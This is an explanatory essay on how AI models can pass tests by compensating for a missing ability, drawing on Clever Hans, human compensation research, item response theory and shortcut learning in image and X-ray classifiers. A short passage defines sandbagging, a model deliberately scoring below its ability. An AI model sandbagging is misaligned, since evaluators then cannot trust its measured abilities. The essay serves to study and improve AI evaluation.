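# How a Strong Ability Can Hide a Missing One When AI Models Are Tested

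## What compensation is, from Clever Hans to language models

AI developers and researchers measure models' abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People usually take a good score as evidence of a particular ability, such as understanding pictures or reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. But a model can sometimes reach the right answers another way. It may recall a text from its training instead of reasoning, or guess from the wording of a question instead of looking at the picture. Such a workaround is called a compensatory strategy. It uses a strong ability in place of the weak or missing one the test was meant to measure. The term doesn't imply intent. Psychologists met the same problem long before computers existed, and their classic case is a horse called Clever Hans.

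### Clever Hans

In 1904 visitors to a courtyard in the north of Berlin could watch a horse named Hans answer arithmetic questions by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. When asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped 9 and then 10. When asked for the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. According to the psychologist Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911, first published in German in 1907), Hans also seemed to read German, tell the time and name musical notes, and experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

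Many people suspected a trick. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, among them the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched von Osten at work. One man watched his head, another his eyes, and others his hands. They found no signal, and on 12 September they unanimously ruled out intentional aid. The commission took no position on whether the horse could think, but many readers of its report believed it had concluded that he could.

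Stumpf then began a proper investigation, and Pfungst, his colleague at the University of Berlin, ran the experiments. The central experiment varied whether the person asking the question knew the answer. Pfungst showed Hans numbered cards, which the questioner could see in some tests but not in others. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody else knew it, he was right in 8% of 49. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. He got 3 sums right out of 31. When the experimenters repeated the problems knowing the answers, he got 29 out of 31.

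The order of the tests also mattered, because Hans's supporters had always had explanations for his failures. They said he was stubborn, or that he noticed when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for him and played pranks. Pfungst therefore alternated the two kinds of trial, so that a tired or stubborn horse would have done badly on both.

Next he asked which sense the horse relied on. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders gave a much less clear result, and it shows how a control that only partly blocks the cue can make a missing ability look real. Hans strained to look around the blinders, and in more than a third of those tests nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He was right in 72% of these doubtful cases, and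 a Berlin newspaper reported that he could answer with blinders on.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner relaxed, the head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, the horse tapped 20. The question was unnecessary, since Hans tapped just as accurately when Pfungst asked nothing, aloud or in his head. AI researchers call this kind of test an ablation test. They remove a supposedly necessary input, repeat the test, and see how much of the score remains.

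An honest questioner could cue the horse without knowing it. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part himself, tapping with his hand while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two of them made the same involuntary movements as the horse's questioners, most of them less than a millimeter, and few ever noticed they were moving.

Hans could not count, but he could detect movements that a circus manager had looked for and missed, and he used that ability in place of arithmetic. The "Clever Hans effect" now refers to any case in which correct answers come from an unintended cue. Image classifiers have also produced correct answers this way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) applies the lesson to current AI, arguing that a correct output does not show how the system arrived at it.

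The same gap appears when researchers give language models tests from child psychology. In one false-belief test, a boy named Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The model has to say where Maxi will look for it. It may answer "the blue one" because it has kept track of what Maxi believes. But van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a model may also give the same answer because the story and its answer were in its training data, or because it picked up on some regularity in the wording.

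### Compensation in people

Clinical psychology has a more developed vocabulary for this than AI research does, because clinicians regularly meet people who function well despite a lasting difficulty. Livingston and Happé (2017), in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, found that researchers often used the word "compensation" but had never agreed on what it meant. They defined it as any process that improves a person's outward behavior while the core deficit, in cognition or in the brain, persists. Someone who compensates therefore appears more able to others than one would expect from a direct measurement of the underlying ability.

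Livingston and Happé's model case is dyslexia, which most researchers trace to a difficulty in processing the sounds of words. Some children with dyslexia grow into adults who read normally. The evidence Livingston and Happé reviewed suggests that these adults still have the difficulty, rather than that it went away or that the ability developed late. Even university students who make no measurable errors in reading or spelling still show the problem with sounds on sensitive tasks, such as naming pictures at speed. These readers seem to read by other means, for example by matching an unfamiliar word to a familiar one with a similar spelling, or by using the meaning of the sentence. This works well enough in comfortable conditions, but they slow down markedly compared with other people when they work against a time limit or in loud background noise.

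An ordinary reading test would miss all of this, as would any test that measures only outward behavior, because two people can behave identically when one has a mild deficit and the other has a severe deficit but compensates heavily. Livingston and Happé therefore recommend measuring the ability thought to be impaired separately, with tasks that do not depend on the symptoms. They also recommend recording accuracy, speed, and how performance changes when the person does a second task at the same time.

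They also describe four ways a person's behavior might come to look better, and the signs each should leave. Their example is social skill in autism, where the underlying ability is theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people think and want.

| What has happened | Behavior | Sensitive tests of the underlying ability | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow compensation | Good in structured settings; fails in fast, ambiguous everyday ones | Clear deficit, though the person may solve explicit problems by logic | Effortful; breaks down under stress |
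| Deep compensation | Good in both structured and everyday settings | No clear deficit, but answers may be slow | The brain takes an unusual route or works harder |
| Genuine remediation | Good in both structured and everyday settings | No deficit | No extra effort, even with a second task |
| Delayed maturation | Good in structured settings; may fail in complex ones | No clear deficit, but slower and poorer at combining several cues | Skills arrive in the normal order, only late |

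The distinctions are hypothetical, and Livingston and Happé state that they need testing. Two years later, *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism* (Livingston, Shah and Happé, 2019) reported some evidence on how people experience compensation, from an online survey of 136 adults, 58 of them with an autism diagnosis. Participants described shallow strategies, such as borrowing phrases from television, and deeper ones, such as storing patterns in how people behave and using them to infer what someone else might be feeling. They found compensating tiring, and harder to keep up when they were stressed or distracted. The strategies were also too slow when a quick conversation took an unexpected turn. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they show what compensation is like for people who know they are doing it but provide little evidence of how common it is.

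This research supplies a useful idea for thinking about AI models: a score obtained in comfortable conditions cannot distinguish an ability from a good substitute for it. The difference tends to appear when someone changes the conditions or measures the ability separately. The research is not evidence that models resemble people with dyslexia or autism. A language model did not grow up with a condition and learn to live with it, and it does not get tired. If it fails when somebody rewords a question, the cause may have no counterpart in human psychology.

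### Faculties and profiles

Claiming that one ability stands in for another requires telling the two apart. A faculty is a broad mental ability that many tasks use, such as perception, memory or reasoning. A capability profile gives a model's level on each of several faculties instead of one total.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) presents such a profile. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten faculties, each worth ten points out of a hundred, comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. The paper applies the list to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

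| Faculty | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned routines do not solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
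| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

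The total more than doubled in two years while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero, which the totals alone don't show. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an imaginary system that scores 90 points overall but zero for memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia despite its high total, so they advise evaluators to publish the profile along with the total.

They also use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which the strengths of an AI system with an uneven profile cover a profound weakness. Their two examples are using very long inputs in place of long-term memory and using external search in place of reliable recall. They argue that anyone who mistakes such a contortion for real breadth will misjudge how close AGI is.

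The scores in the table are an example from a particular date, not a description of today's models. A zero can mean different things. GPT-4 got zero for vision because, in this assessment, it could not take in images at all, which is a more obvious gap than accepting images and reading them badly. A single score can also hide uneven results. GPT-5's 4 points for working memory consist of full marks for text, half marks for tasks that combine text, sound or images, one point out of four for images and none for sound. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten faculties equally is only one reasonable choice. The list of faculties also comes from research on people, and a model's abilities need not divide along the same lines.

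### Competence and performance

A test can overstate a system's ability, but it can also understate it. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows on a particular occasion and under particular conditions. A child may understand that Maxi has a false belief and still answer wrongly because the wording of the question confused her. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar case in language models. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one, yet score badly because it cannot answer in the format the test demands.

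Comparisons with people can be unfair for the same reason. Human participants often get instructions and practice rounds before the test, while researchers commonly give a model only the question.

One mistake is anthropomorphism, which here means assuming that an animal or model has a human ability because a person would need it to give the same answer. Von Osten made this mistake about his horse, and kept making it even after he saw the horse fail the tests with blinders. The opposite mistake is to dismiss an ability because a model uses it in an unfamiliar way, or to hold the model to a standard that people would not meet either. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for this tendency in the study of animals.

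Comparing scores with chance level, the score that random guessing would earn, helps limit both mistakes. On questions with four options, for example, chance level is 25%, so a model that scores 30% has shown very little. A model that still scores 60% without the picture it was supposed to look at must be using some other source of information. Hans could tap any number, so guessing would rarely have made him right, and Pfungst thought his few successes with questioners who didn't know the answer were accidental. Pfungst also had to watch for cues from other people who knew the answers. In one series on calendar dates, Hans got 4 of 14 answers right, and it turned out that his keeper had been standing nearby and had known all four.

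### What compensation is not

Other things can also pull a score away from the ability behind it, and they call for different remedies.

A model may deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Unlike compensation, which makes the score too high as a measure of the ability, sandbagging makes it too low.

A model can compensate for a missing ability without lying, because lying means asserting what one believes to be false. The model may give only true answers, as Hans did whenever he could see a questioner who knew the answer. The commission of 1904 investigated deception and correctly found none, but this did not help it determine whether the horse could add.

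Finally, a test may have leaked, meaning that its questions, or close copies of them, ended up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes the score much less meaningful. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI companies sometimes inflate their results this way, and they advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or use similar but distinct ones. Contamination is a fault in how people handled the test, while compensation can occur even on new questions, as it did with every new sum that visitors gave Hans. The two overlap when a leaked question lets a model recall an answer it was supposed to work out.

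Researchers have looked for several kinds of compensation in AI models. A model may use incidental cues instead of the intended skill, guess from text instead of looking at an image, rely on expectation instead of perception, or recall an answer instead of reasoning. It may also use long inputs, notes and search in place of memory, or fluent, confident writing in place of knowledge.

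## How a test score combines several abilities

Whether a strong ability can cover for a weak one depends partly on whether the question offers a second way to reach the answer. Item response theory, a statistical method used in educational testing, estimates abilities from right and wrong answers to "items", which are single questions or tasks. It includes formulas for both kinds of question, and researchers can use them to calculate how much a missing ability should lower a score.

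### One ability

A percentage score depends on which questions the examiner chose. A student with 60% on a hard exam may be more able than one with 90% on an easy exam. Item response theory deals with this by giving each test taker an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer then depends on the gap between them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, write the simplest version like this:

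P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 95% when it is three units above, and 12% when it is two units below.

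Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so statisticians start with a table of who answered which items correctly and search for the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. The zero point is a convention, and they often set it at the average ability of the group they tested.

### Adding abilities or multiplying them

Many test items require more than one ability. Tamano and Mochihashi (2023), in *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, give the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A student who knows how to handle only fractions or only equations will fail.

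Item response theory has two ways to combine abilities. In the compensatory form, the abilities are added together before the logistic function turns the total into a probability:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

The weights a₁ and a₂ express how strongly the item draws on each ability. Only the total matters, so a surplus of one ability can make up for a shortage of the other. In the non-compensatory form, each ability has its own difficulty and gives its own probability, and the probabilities are multiplied:

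P(correct) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

A product of probabilities cannot exceed the smallest of them, so the weakest required ability sets the upper limit. Items that follow the first formula are compensatory, and those that follow the second are bottlenecked.

Model A and Model B are imaginary AI models. Model A is excellent with language (3) but has very poor vision (−2). Model B is moderate at both (0.5 each). All weights are 1 and all difficulties are 0.

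| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 0.5 |
| Vision | −2 | 0.5 |
| Success on a compensatory item | 73% | 73% |
| Success on a bottlenecked item | 11% | 39% |
| Score on a test with 75% compensatory items | 58% | 65% |

On a compensatory item, both models' abilities add up to 1, so each has a σ(1) = 73% chance of answering correctly. On a bottlenecked item, model A has a 95% chance of completing the language part but only a 12% chance of completing the vision part, so its chance of answering correctly is the product, 11%. Model B has a 62% chance on each part, which gives it a 39% chance of answering correctly.

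Suppose that a test of picture understanding has a flaw its designer hasn't noticed: a good reader can answer three in four of the questions from their wording alone. Model A scores 58% and Model B scores 65%. B looks only slightly better, although it succeeds more than three times as often on the questions that require sight. If 90% of the questions could be answered from their wording, the scores would be 67% and 70%. If all of them could, both models would score 73%, and a longer test would not help to tell them apart.

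An evaluator could distinguish A from B by reporting scores on the bottlenecked questions separately, or by running an ablation test in which the models answer without the pictures. Waiting for A to improve would not help if only its language ability improved, because its score would rise on the compensatory questions but stay almost the same on the bottlenecked ones.

### When the evaluator uses the wrong formula

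Evaluators normally infer abilities from answers, which requires choosing a formula. Most choose the compensatory one. Tamano and Mochihashi explain that the non-compensatory formula needs more data and gives less precise estimates. The choice also seemed harmless for a long time. In a simulation study they cite, DeMars (2016) generated answers with a non-compensatory formula, fitted both formulas to those answers, and found almost equal errors on average. The remaining difference disappeared as the skills became more strongly correlated.

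The averages concealed large errors for one group of test takers. Buchholz and Hartig (2018), whose study Tamano and Mochihashi also describe, studied simulated test takers with one high skill and one low skill. When the researchers fitted the compensatory formula to answers from bottlenecked items, their estimates of the high skill were far too low.

A compensatory formula, in which strengths cover weaknesses, can underestimate the strong skill instead of overestimating the weak one. Suppose every item is bottlenecked, so that Model A succeeds 11% of the time, and the evaluator knows from a separate test that A's vision is −2. Under the compensatory formula, an 11% success rate implies a total of about −2, so the evaluator would put A's language at about 0 when it is really 3. The formula assumes that good language would make up for weak vision on some items, so A's failures count as evidence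 of poor language.

*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) shows the same error at a more realistic size, using a simulation of a million learners and 120 problems, of which 100 required two skills and the rest only one. The researchers measured each skill in standard deviations, a unit of how much learners typically differ from the average. For learners in the top quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other, the compensatory formula underestimated the high skill by about 0.4 on average, but its estimates of the low skill were within 0.02. It overestimated the skills of learners close to average on both by roughly 0.05 to 0.13.

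Compensation in AI models usually involves the reverse mistake. The evaluator treats the items as bottlenecked, believing that every question requires the picture, but the model can also answer from the wording. Model A then succeeds 73% of the time. Its language skill gives it a 95% chance on the language part, so the evaluator infers a 77% chance on the visual part. That corresponds to a vision skill of about 1.2, when the true value is −2. Tamano and colleagues expect the low skill to be overestimated in this way because the mathematics of their case is reversed, but they have not yet simulated it.

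### Which formula fits real tasks

Few researchers have compared the two forms on AI models. Huang and colleagues did so in July 2026 with 1,040 planning puzzles of eight kinds. In some, the model had to work out which actions were possible in the current situation, or what the world would look like after an action. In others, it had to decide whether any sequence of actions could lead to a given situation. Models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families answered directly, after written reasoning, or with files where they could keep notes on their search.

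The researchers then compared how well each formula explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. They used two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters. Lower values are better. They also checked how well each formula predicted answers they had held back.

| Formula | Held-back answers predicted correctly | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
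| Two abilities, added | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two abilities, multiplied | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |

The multiplied form fits best, and Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one planning ability cannot fully offset weakness in the other. The comparison with the one-ability formula supports this conclusion, though the gain is modest. The comparison with the added form is weaker evidence than it looks, because the version they fitted gives both abilities the same weight on every item. Only the total of the two abilities matters in that version, so a single number could replace them. It was therefore bound to perform about as well as the one-ability formula and to be penalized for its extra parameters. A fairer comparison would use an added form that lets some items depend more on one ability and some on the other.

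Huang and colleagues call one ability operational reasoning, which covers single actions and their immediate effects. They call the other structural enumeration, which means working through the set of situations that could arise. Operational reasoning improved in larger models and when models wrote out their reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly changed.

An experiment on one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, supports the distinction without relying on the formulas. The model scored 57% on questions about which situations could be reached when it reasoned in writing. It scored 70% when the researchers gave it a complete and correct list of the reachable situations, and 35% when it had to write a program to produce the list itself. It could make some use of the list but was bad at generating it.

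The format of a question also changed which ability it required. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, models that reasoned in writing scored 69% when they chose from several options and about 3% when they had to produce the answer. Lucky guesses explain some of the difference, but a model given options also doesn't have to come up with candidate answers itself. A model can therefore pass a multiple-choice version of a question without the ability it lacked on the open-ended version.

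These puzzles are all formal, and the models all have publicly downloadable weights and at most 27 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 may not share this weakness.

### Working from what each item demands

Another drawback of using ordinary item response theory for AI is that its estimates depend on the group of models tested, which changes every few months. Some researchers therefore describe in advance what each item demands, then estimate a system's abilities from its own successes and failures.

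*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a measurement layout, a diagram of which abilities and task features affect the result, with a formula for each connection. In its example, a software agent in a simulated 3D room must fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent has to understand that the hidden reward still exists, remember where it is, and get there. If it fails, a weakness in any of these three abilities could be the cause. If it does well on other tasks that need only memory or only navigation, it probably failed because it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

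Measurement layouts can add abilities that can replace each other and multiply those that cannot. For 68 agents entered in the Animal-AI Olympics competition, Burden and colleagues multiplied navigation and vision, since an agent that cannot see the reward gains nothing from moving well. They found that some mid-ranked agents were noticeably better at one of these abilities than the other.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) automated the task of describing the demands of thousands of test items. They wrote 18 scoring guides, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above. A language model, GPT-4o, then rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

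To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues use only items that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other, and find the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, with an average accuracy of 62% on these items. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3.

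Zhou and colleagues also rated three features that affect an item's difficulty but aren't part of the skill being tested: how unusual the item is, how long it takes to read and complete, and how hard it is to guess. Using only these ratings, a statistical predictor could tell which of two answers was correct about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the success on common benchmarks is therefore predictable without knowing what the questions are meant to test.

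### From averaging to the weakest link

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, combined these two methods, and they avoided a strict choice between adding and multiplying. For each ability an item needs, they take the margin, meaning the system's ability minus the item's demand. They then pool the margins with a rule called the soft minimum:

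z = α − (1/τ) · log( (1/K) · Σ e^(−τ·m) )

In this formula, m is a margin, K is the number of abilities the item needs, and Σ adds up one term for each ability. The constant α shifts all the results up or down, and the chance of success is σ(z). When τ (tau) is close to 0, z is the plain average of the margins, so strengths fully offset weaknesses. As τ grows, the lowest margin counts for more, until it alone decides the result.

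With α set to 0, Model A, whose margins are 3 and −2, has a 62% chance of success under averaging. That chance falls to 21% at τ = 1, 16% at τ = 2, and 12% at the weakest-link extreme. Model B stays at 62% throughout because its two margins are equal.

Prunty and colleagues assembled 19,535 text items from 22 benchmarks and had two language models rate them on 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged others that nearly always occurred together, which left eight. They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI and found that the profiles had much the same shape. On a scale where each unit corresponds to one level of demand, the six systems averaged 5.6 for factual memory and about 4 for both language and social understanding. They averaged 2.0 for planning actions, 1.2 for reasoning about how objects and actions cause results, and 0.3 for keeping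 track of things described as out of sight. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from the others mainly in planning and control, and its factual knowledge was not much better than theirs.

These numbers are reliable only if the method can separate one ability from another. To check this, Prunty and colleagues invented 20 artificial test takers with known abilities, simulated their answers, and tried to recover the abilities from the answers alone. They measured the correlation between true and recovered values, where 1 is perfect. Compared with plain averaging, setting τ = 1 raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.90 for language and from 0.73 to 0.92 for factual memory, but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.76 for reasoning about objects and actions. The researchers chose τ = 1 as the best compromise.

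Language is hard to isolate because every item requires it, and 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. There are no language-free items for comparison, and hardly any demand enough language for that alone to cause a failure. When a system gets an item wrong, the cause could be language or any other ability the item required. If the abilities combine by averaging, each contributes only a little to the result, and the contributions of abilities that every item requires are hard to tell apart.

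The recovery test does not show that real tasks behave as they would at τ = 1. Prunty and colleagues generated and analyzed the answers with the same rule, and they state that this leaves the rule's validity on real tasks untested. The test also showed that the shape of a profile can be recovered more reliably than its overall level, because raising every ability by one unit and lowering α by one unit leaves the predicted answers unchanged. When they gave each artificial test taker its own α, they recovered the shape well (0.92) but the overall level hardly at all (0.12). Using a single α for the whole group solved this, but levels then have meaning only in comparison with the other systems in the group.

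A further weakness, which matters more for compensation, is that the ratings describe what an item demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system may reach the same result by another strategy. In programming, for example, people rely on planning and practiced skill, while an AI system may often succeed by matching statistical patterns. If a rater marks an item as needing planning and a model solves it from familiar patterns, the method counts this as evidence of planning. Better statistics cannot correct this error. Someone has to check the rating against what the model can do when it cannot rely on those patterns.

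### Why separate abilities look like one

AI models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The single weighted combination of the twelve scores that captures the most variation between models accounted for 79.4% of it. When psychologists find this pattern in people's test scores, they speak of a general factor, or g.

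Other studies report similar results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% that psychologists usually find in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data come from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so the two results are not independent. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which analyzes single questions, finds that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but that up to three factors explain more than would be expected from random data.

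A large general factor follows almost automatically when benchmark scores are correlated, so it does not by itself reveal how models work inside. If p benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (p − 1)r) / p. With twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, this gives 81%, close to what Zhu found. One ordinary explanation for the correlations is that developers improve many things at once. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, although being tall does not help a child define a word. Newer AI models likewise tend to have more training data and better training methods, so their language and vision may both improve without either depending on the other.

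Some evidence supports this explanation. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range includes no fall. Model size plays a similar role in older data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a study of 29 language models in which the largest of three factors correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

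Even when one factor explains most of the variation in scores, models can still differ in ways that matter. Zhu tried to predict scores on benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other benchmarks. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better with linear methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) rate each model with a single number and find that it predicts most scores well. But they also point to an analysis in which a second component separated models that were strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics from the rest. Anthropic's Claude models commonly had this profile at the time.

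Researchers cannot tell from the general factor whether one ability can make up for another on a given question. Compensatory and bottlenecked items both produce positive correlations when abilities improve together, and DeMars found the two formulas hardest to tell apart when abilities are correlated. The number of factors researchers find also depends on which models they include. Zhou and colleagues note that published conclusions changed within a few months, probably for this reason.

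A factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks, because it relies on differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, and if all the models in an analysis did the same, there would be no differences to analyze. A factor analysis misses any ability that the benchmarks leave out, too. Zhu's main analysis excluded the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it, so a model with Model A's language and vision abilities could have ranked near the top.

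## Accidental cues in place of the intended skill

A model may get around a test by picking up a detail that happens to accompany the right answer, such as a copyright tag in the corner of a photograph, even without a broad ability such as language. AI researchers call this a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world ones.

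### How a model learns a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network could have labeled them all correctly by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location. Training rewards any rule that predicts the label, and nothing in the pictures indicated which rule the researchers wanted.

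Developers usually test a model on examples that they set aside at random before training. These come from the same collection as the training examples, so they contain the same coincidences. The network did well on such a test, but when the researchers moved the stars and moons to new positions, it did no better than guessing. Relying on a shortcut is different from overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its particular training examples. An overfitted model fails on new examples from the same collection, so an ordinary test reveals the problem, but a model that relies on a shortcut passes that test.

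Coincidences like this are common in real data. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass but then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because most of the new cows will be standing on grass too. With the usual training methods, a network also tends to learn little more once it has learned a simple rule that works.

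Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut could adequately explain its results. They don't deny that neural networks can acquire such abilities.

### The tag on the horse pictures

In a well-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type, and the other was a deep neural network that had already been trained on a much larger collection. They were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100.

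The researchers then made heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. Their method starts with the model's final score and works backward through its layers. At each step, it divides the score among the units in the layer below in proportion to what they contributed:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) · R_k

Here R_k is unit k's share of the score, and z_jk is unit j's contribution to unit k. The calculation ends at the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score.

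The neural network's heatmap was brightest over the horse and rider, but the older classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's result barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier detected a horse.

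A tag on a fifth of the pictures can't account for the whole score. To find the classifier's other strategies without studying every heatmap, the researchers used a program that sorts heatmaps into groups by similarity. Of the four groups it found for horses, two centered on the tag, one on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other equipment, since many of the pictures came from riding competitions.

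The same program found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through the heatmaps themselves. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the edges of the rectangular ones. In airplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognize airplanes.

### X-rays from another hospital

Shortcuts matter more in medicine, where a model may be used at a hospital that didn't supply its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without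 it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first score was high because the hospital alone was a good clue to the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH.

A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient can score well on pneumonia detection, because about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If someone picks one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, the rule ranks them correctly in 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both come from the same hospital, and each such tie counts as half. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

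The researchers also trained a network to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital, partly because of the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients. To find out whether the pneumonia networks used this information, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed.

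| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

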